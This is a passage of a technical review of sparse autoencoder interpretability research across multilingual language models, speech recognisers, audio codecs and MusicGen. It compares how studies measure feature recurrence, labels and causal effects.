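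A model's weak performance in a language can affect both the patch and the measurement, as happened with Kashmiri. Gemma's translations into Kashmiri were so poor that almost any patch changed the output language, and all four kinds of patch took effect at layer 17, without the usual one-layer gap between language and content. In one set of translations from English into Kashmiri, the language detector also labelled 91.8% of the unpatched outputs as Hindi. A patch meant to switch the output to Hindi could therefore change very little by that measure, and Qian and Scherrer left the pair out of their comparison.

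## Sparse autoencoder features across languages, speech and music

Patching tests components that the model already has, such as layers and heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks a layer's vectors into thousands of candidate features, and researchers then look for the ones that matter. In a test on two of Google's Gemma models, most of the features that recurred across languages had little or no consistent effect on translation, so recurrence alone doesn't show that a feature is a shared mechanism.

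### What an SAE feature is

An SAE turns an internal vector x into feature activations f(x) and rebuilds x from them. If dⱼ is column j of the decoder matrix W_dec, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

so feature j always contributes the same direction, multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΩ(f)

where Ω penalises the use of many features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Top-k SAEs have no penalty and simply keep the k largest activations.

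To intervene on a feature, a researcher can multiply its activation by α, which changes the reconstruction by

Δ = (α − 1) fⱼ(x) dⱼ

If fⱼ = 3 and dⱼ = (0.2, 0.4), doubling the feature (α = 2) adds (0.6, 1.2), and ablating it (α = 0) subtracts the same vector. Scaling an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so some researchers add a fixed amount instead.

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly. Qian and Scherrer measure the fidelity of the reconstruction as 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, so a vector of length 10 with an error of length 3 has a fidelity of 0.7. Changing features cannot affect the part missing from the reconstruction. This may help explain why no set of sparse features reproduced the default towards English that they had located by patching, although a single direction did. By contrast, sparse features clearly represented the later distinction between related languages,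 but interventions at the last token did not change the output language.

### From examples to labels

To find out what a feature responds to in text, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. If the feature is active on "Monday" in one passage and "Friday" in another, the label might be "days of the week". Researchers can test the label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

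Both steps are harder in an unfamiliar language. A feature that is active only on Hindi text might respond to the language, to Devanagari script, or to a topic that the Hindi texts happen to cover, and a researcher who cannot read Hindi may not notice the topic. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a non-Latin-script language in Roman letters activates a largely different set of features, so a label derived from one script may fail in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) first selects features by how often each is active in each language, which doesn't require reading the texts. These features identify a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard detector, but someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

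In audio, a snippet as short as a token is almost useless for labeling a feature. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, note that one of MusicGen's time steps lasts about 20 milliseconds. They therefore averaged each feature's activation over whole clips, most of them about ten seconds long, and derived its label from the ten clips with the highest averages. But a clip can contain drums, a voice and an echo at once, and the average doesn't show when the feature was active. Listening is also slow. For an SAE with 65,536 features, they estimated that playing ten clips for each of just 1% of the features would take 18 hours.

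They automated the labelling, using Google's Gemini model to write free-form descriptions and a set of music classifiers called Essentia to choose from fixed tags. Eighty people then picked the best label for each feature in a sample and rated their confidence in it. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. These ratings do not show that the labels were right, because raters could be confident that a label was the best of several poor options.

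To label speech features in *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues joined the frames where a feature was active into two-second chunks and ran an audio captioning model on them. This produced useful labels such as "ringing alarms", but a feature for the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, so the researchers also used a forced aligner and gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of its active frames. In 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's, at least one active feature had the right phoneme label. This test is lenient because an average of 50 features are active in each frame.

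Researchers can also relate features to acoustic properties that software can calculate from the sound, instead of naming them. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits linear maps from features to pitch, loudness and brightness.

### Translation features that recur in Gemma

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, asked whether features that recur across languages do the same job in each. They studied how a model starts to translate a text rather than summarise or answer it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, had reported a small group of features for starting translation in Gemma 2, using English prompts and English source sentences. Doubling one of these features reduced unfaithful outputs from 19.2% to 10.4% in English-to-Chinese translation.

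Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and extended it to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used 960 examples available in several languages, 98 for discovery and 862 for testing. The method has three stages:

1. The frequency filter keeps features that are active in more than 60% of cases at one of three places: just before the source text, at the name of the target language, or at the end of the translation. It also requires a high average activation and keeps at most 50 features per place.
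2. The consistency filter ablates each remaining feature and records how the vector at the last token changes. It keeps the feature if a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the variation in these changes.
3. The intervention ablates or doubles the feature at the last token of the prompt while the model translates the test examples. The researchers measure the change in COMET, a learned score of translation quality, which ranged from about 52 to 78 for the unmodified models.

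They ran the first two stages separately in four settings that varied the source, target and prompt languages. The stages left 42 to 83 features per setting in Gemma 2 and 45 to 206 in Gemma 3. In Gemma 2, 22 features appeared in all four settings, and coincidentally the same number did in Gemma 3.

The third stage separated these features sharply in Gemma 2. The table shows the changes in COMET for three of the 22 features, where (L10, 5717) means feature 5,717 in layer 10.

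| Feature and intervention | English to Chinese, English prompt | Chinese to English, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (L10, 5717), doubled | +4.61 | +2.33 | +5.22 | +3.66 |
| (L10, 5717), ablated | −5.85 | −0.49 | −3.96 | −4.79 |
| (L2, 15089), doubled | +0.06 | −0.29 | −0.92 | +0.31 |
| (L2, 15089), ablated | +0.08 | −0.20 | +0.44 | −0.18 |
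| (L25, 348), doubled | −1.96 | −19.72 | −4.52 | −8.70 |
| (L25, 348), ablated | −8.82 | +2.96 | −8.74 | −12.07 |

Only feature (L10, 5717) behaves like a switch for translation, since doubling it improves results and ablating it worsens them in every setting. Changing (L2, 15089) has small effects that vary in sign. Changing (L25, 348) has large effects, but doubling it always worsens results and ablating it usually does too, so many kinds of output may depend on it staying at roughly its normal strength.

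The first two stages could not have distinguished these features. The frequency filter uses only translation prompts, so a feature that responds to the colon before the source text would pass in every language. The consistency filter is also weaker than it seems because, by the formula for Δ, changing feature j at its own layer always moves the reconstruction along dⱼ. A consistent direction is therefore partly built into the SAE and does not show that later layers use it. Wu and colleagues reported that more consistent features have larger effects, but all 22 features here passed the 95% threshold.

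The effect of feature (L10, 5717) extended well beyond the settings used to find it. Nguyen and colleagues tested 23 combinations of source, target and prompt language, including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Doubling the feature raised the COMET score in all of them, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and ablating it always lowered the score. Feature (L20, 2456) in Gemma 3 played a similar role. Ablating it lowered the score in 22 settings. Doubling it raised the score by at most 2.50 points, and the gains were statistically significant in 18 or 19 settings (the paper gives both numbers).

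The gains seem to come from making the model translate more often. In translation from English to Chinese, doubling feature (L10, 5717) reduced the share of outputs in the wrong language from 35.6% to 21.9%, and ablating it raised the share to 52.9%. If the 13.7% of outputs that changed each gained about 34 points, this would account for the whole increase of 4.61. Ablation may have done so little in translation from Chinese to English because an English summary of a Chinese text would not count as output in the wrong language, and COMET may penalise such a summary less than a reply in the wrong language.

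Two controls are less conclusive than the main result. Doubling the feature barely changed summaries or the recognition of names, which suggests that it is specific to translation. But the model's summaries scored only 0.007 to 0.131 out of 1 before the intervention, so they had little room to get worse. In the other control, the researchers doubled the 20 features that had passed both filters in the first setting but not in all four. None raised COMET by more than 0.65, but neither of the two features that Wu and colleagues highlighted was among the 42 found in that setting. The lists may differ because Wu and colleagues describe searching the feed-forward layers, while Nguyen and colleagues used SAEs for the residual stream.

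In Gemma 3, the contrast between one effective feature and 21 ineffective ones is less clear. Six others also had positive effects when doubled and negative effects when ablated in all four discovery settings, but these effects were smaller. Ablating another feature, (L12, 273), lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, far more than ablating (L20, 2456) did, but doubling (L12, 273) also did harm. The count of one effective feature therefore depends on requiring a sizeable effect in both directions.

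Recurrence is still useful for narrowing the search, since 22 features are easier to test than tens of thousands, but it is poor evidence that a feature contributes to the task. The study covers only two small models from the same developer and SAEs of one width, so it cannot show how common such switches are. A sparser set of SAEs for Gemma 3 yielded only four consistent features in a preliminary test. The researchers also changed one feature at a time and only at the last token, so features that act jointly, or earlier in the prompt, could seem ineffective.

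### Tracing features between layers

An SAE describes a single layer, but a multilingual circuit runs through many. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used a related method that predicts the outputs of feed-forward networks instead of copying a vector. A feature computed at layer ℓ can contribute to that layer and every later one:

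m̂_ℓ′ = Σ_{ℓ ≤ ℓ′} W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ′} z_ℓ + b_dec^{ℓ′}

Here z_ℓ holds the feature activations at layer ℓ, and m̂_ℓ′ is the predicted output at layer ℓ′. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raises or lowers later features. They held the attention weights fixed, so the graphs show information moving between positions but not why attention moves it there.

They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they calculated the share pₗ of its activations in each language and the normalised entropy

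H = −Σₗ pₗ ln pₗ / ln 5

A feature active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one split equally between English and French scores 0.43. The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. This pattern held for every mixture of languages and for a model trained without English. A shared middle stage therefore does not require English, although English may still shape it when it dominates the data. A four-layer model did not show the pattern.

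Entropy measures recurrence, so it has the same weakness as the frequency filter. A feature for full stops would score close to 1 without carrying shared meaning. The graphs are more informative because they estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular answer, and the interventions test some of those contributions. Harrasse and colleagues set late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another. The target language's word rose substantially in the ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or searching for the right strengths. This is evidence that late-layer features help choose the output language, as is the patching of heads in other multilingual models, but the features do not fully control that choice.

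### Speech features that recur between training runs

In speech, the main test of recurrence has been to train the SAE again. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same HuBERT layer from different random starts. This tests less than the inter-seed agreement of attributions did, because the speech model itself stays the same. They counted a feature as matched if some feature in the other SAE was active on largely the same frames. If A and B are the two sets of frames, the criterion is

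|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| > 0.5

Two features that are each active on 100 frames need to share at least 67 of them.

| HuBERT layer | Matched features out of 6,144, on speech | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

According to the paper's summary, over half of the features are consistent, but for speech this holds only in the last two layers shown. In layer 12, the share fell to 37% on music and 30% on environmental sounds. The detailed results compare SAEs trained from different random starts only for HuBERT. For Whisper, they compare an SAE with an earlier stage of its own training. Features from the two speech models rarely matched, with at most 180 in common at any layer shown.

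For comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features recurred in the text model Llama 3 8B. This does not mean that speech features are more stable, because the Llama SAE had about 21 times as many features and *AudioSAE* introduced its own criterion for a match.

### Removing a concept from speech

A few SAE features can be enough to detect a property even when many more contribute to it. If ten features all indicate a speaker's accent, a classifier needs only one of them, but erasing the accent means removing all ten. Aparin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy, with between 10 and 150 features enough to identify the speaker's gender or distinguish clean from noisy speech, while erasing accent required removing about 2,000.

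Aparin and colleagues also tried to erase the letter A from recordings of five people saying the English alphabet. Removing the 1,152 features that best distinguished it, or 19% of the dictionary, almost entirely prevented a classifier from recognising it. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until they removed more than 27%. Some features are therefore specific to one vowel, but the margin is narrow. By contrast, they cite work on text models that erased a concept by removing only tens of features. The speech tests measure what a classifier can recover, so they do not show whether Whisper would stop writing the letter.

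### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

*AudioSAE* used steering to test how features affect the small version of Whisper. The researchers changed 100 features associated with mistaking other sounds for speech. The share of non-speech audio classified as speech fell from 37% to 11%, averaged across three collections. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%, but tripling the steering strength raised it to 98.4%.

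The later study of Whisper's hallucinations by Aparin and colleagues needed even fewer features. They trained a classifier to predict when Whisper would accept a non-speech recording as speech, and selected the 25 most informative features for the small model and 10 for large-v3. They then shifted each feature's activation zⱼ by a multiple of its usual size:

zⱼ′ = zⱼ + α sⱼ z̄ⱼ

Here z̄ⱼ is the feature's average activation, and sⱼ is −1 for features that promote hallucination and +1 for features that oppose it. Of the settings that kept English usable, the table shows those with the lowest hallucination rates.

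| Measure | Small, before | Small, steered | Large-v3, before | Large-v3, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech accepted as speech | 72.63% | 14.11% | 86.88% | 27.33% |
| Word error rate, clear English | 3.50% | 4.45% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Character error rate, Chinese (AISHELL-1) | 26.98% | 92.98% | 10.54% | 66.24% |

The features strongly affect the outcome, but they are not specific to hallucination, since steering them made the small model's Chinese transcription almost useless, with an error rate of 92.98%. The researchers suggest that the SAE distorts Chinese because its training data contained none. But inserting the SAE without steering raised the error rate to only 36.04% on average across layers, so most of the increase probably comes from steering.

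Both studies also judge success by Whisper's own estimate of the probability that a recording contains no speech, and the second adds Whisper's confidence in its transcript. Steering could change these estimates more than it changes the text. Using them also makes the comparison with *Calm-Whisper*, which masked or retrained decoder heads, only approximate. On the same clips of city sounds, large-v3 starts at 95.98% by Whisper's estimates and at 99.97% in the *Calm-Whisper* results.

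Models that generate speech allow a more direct check because people can hear the result. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) raised the probability of laughter in CosyVoice3's output from 0.02 to 0.79. They also changed the speaker's perceived gender and speaking rate while preserving the words.

### Accent in audio codecs

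SAEs are harder to apply to codec tokens. Aparin and colleagues abandoned EnCodec because the SAE used about as many features as the original vector had entries. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried EnCodec again, along with DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. They averaged each recording's vectors over time, trained SAEs of 16 different sizes and sparsities, and used the features to distinguish American from British accents.

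The measure of interpretability is the change in the classifier's F1 score when it uses SAE features instead of the original vector. At the highest sparsity and smallest dictionary, the score fell by 17.3 points for EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, 5.6 for DAC and 4.5 for SpeechTokenizer. EnCodec's score fell by less at 1.5 kilobits per second, 7.3 points, perhaps because it uses fewer codebooks at that rate.

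They also separated which features were active from how strongly they were active. For the activations (0, 3, 0, 1.5), the position version is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the magnitude version is (3, 1.5). SpeechTokenizer lost 7.2 points with positions alone and 23.8 with magnitudes alone, so accent depends mostly on which of its features are active. DAC lost 9.8 points with positions alone and 5.0 with magnitudes alone. A label such as "British vowel" would suit DAC's features less well, since the same features may be active for both accents at different strengths.

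This measures interpretability only in a narrow sense. Wang and colleagues did not label individual features or change the codecs' output, and a high score shows only that a sparse code preserves the accent. The score also depends on the classifier, since DAC did slightly better with magnitudes alone than with the full activations, which contain the same magnitudes.

### Features in MusicGen

Singh and colleagues applied SAEs to MusicGen itself, using about 160,000 music clips. They trained 40 SAEs, covering five layers of the small and large models with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. They kept the 4,697 features that were active in 1% to 25% of clips. Half of these came from a single SAE on layer 2 of the large model, so the total is weak evidence of how concepts are distributed through the network.

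Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums or baroque harpsichord. Others, including one for a single instrument holding a single note, had no standard name. Researchers using a probe would have found these unnamed features only if they had thought to look for them.

The evidence that features recur across SAEs consists of selected examples, and the researchers do not report what fraction of all features recurred. Three SAEs with different settings each had a feature for distorted rock at layer 36, and two had one for string orchestra at layer 2. The researchers found these matches by counting how many clips two features had in common among the ten that activated each most strongly. Most pairs with any clips in common had only one, so close matches were unusual.

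To steer MusicGen, the researchers added a feature's direction at its maximum observed strength while the model responded to the prompt "Simple melody". They counted an improvement if the music became more similar to the feature's ten strongest clips, as measured by the audio-text model CLAP. This happened for 268 of 1,071 features, with rates from 15% to 35% depending on the SAE. Random changes to the music would have increased similarity in about half of the cases, but steering moved the music away from its target for most features. Using the maximum strength may have damaged some of the output.

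A listening test gives better evidence for the features that did work. Ten people each heard ten sets of three clips: one unsteered, one steered with the feature, and one steered by the same amount in a random direction. In each set, they picked the clip that best matched an example of the target. They picked the clip steered with the feature 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result. The test used only the 50 features with the best CLAP results, so it shows that some features can steer MusicGen, but not how many.

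### Recurrence, labels and effects compared

| Study | Recurrence | Labels | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, translation | 22 features in all four language settings | Inferred from changes in the output | One feature per model clearly works in both directions |
| Harrasse and colleagues, multilingual text | Middle-layer features active in all five languages | From activations and graphs | Groups of features shift the output language, often incompletely |
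| Aparin and colleagues, *AudioSAE* | 7% to 70% between random starts, HuBERT only | Captions and phonemes | 100 features reduce false detection of speech |
| Aparin and colleagues, Whisper hallucinations | Not tested | Association with hallucination only | 10 to 25 features work, but damage Chinese |
| Wang and colleagues, codecs | Not tested | Accent classification only | Not tested |
| Singh and colleagues, MusicGen | Selected examples | Gemini and Essentia, with human ratings | 25% improve by CLAP, and listeners recognise the best |

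The first column combines different kinds of recurrence. Nguyen and colleagues compared languages using the same SAE, while *AudioSAE* compared retrained SAEs on the same recordings. Recurrence across retrained SAEs may be better evidence that a feature matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that in text models, the features that recur between training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little effect individually, although together they often span the same few dimensions in each run.

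Only Nguyen and colleagues systematically measured both recurrence and causal effect on the same features. *AudioSAE* compares SAEs trained with different seeds on HuBERT but tests steering on Whisper, so its results cannot show whether the features that control Whisper would reappear in a second SAE.
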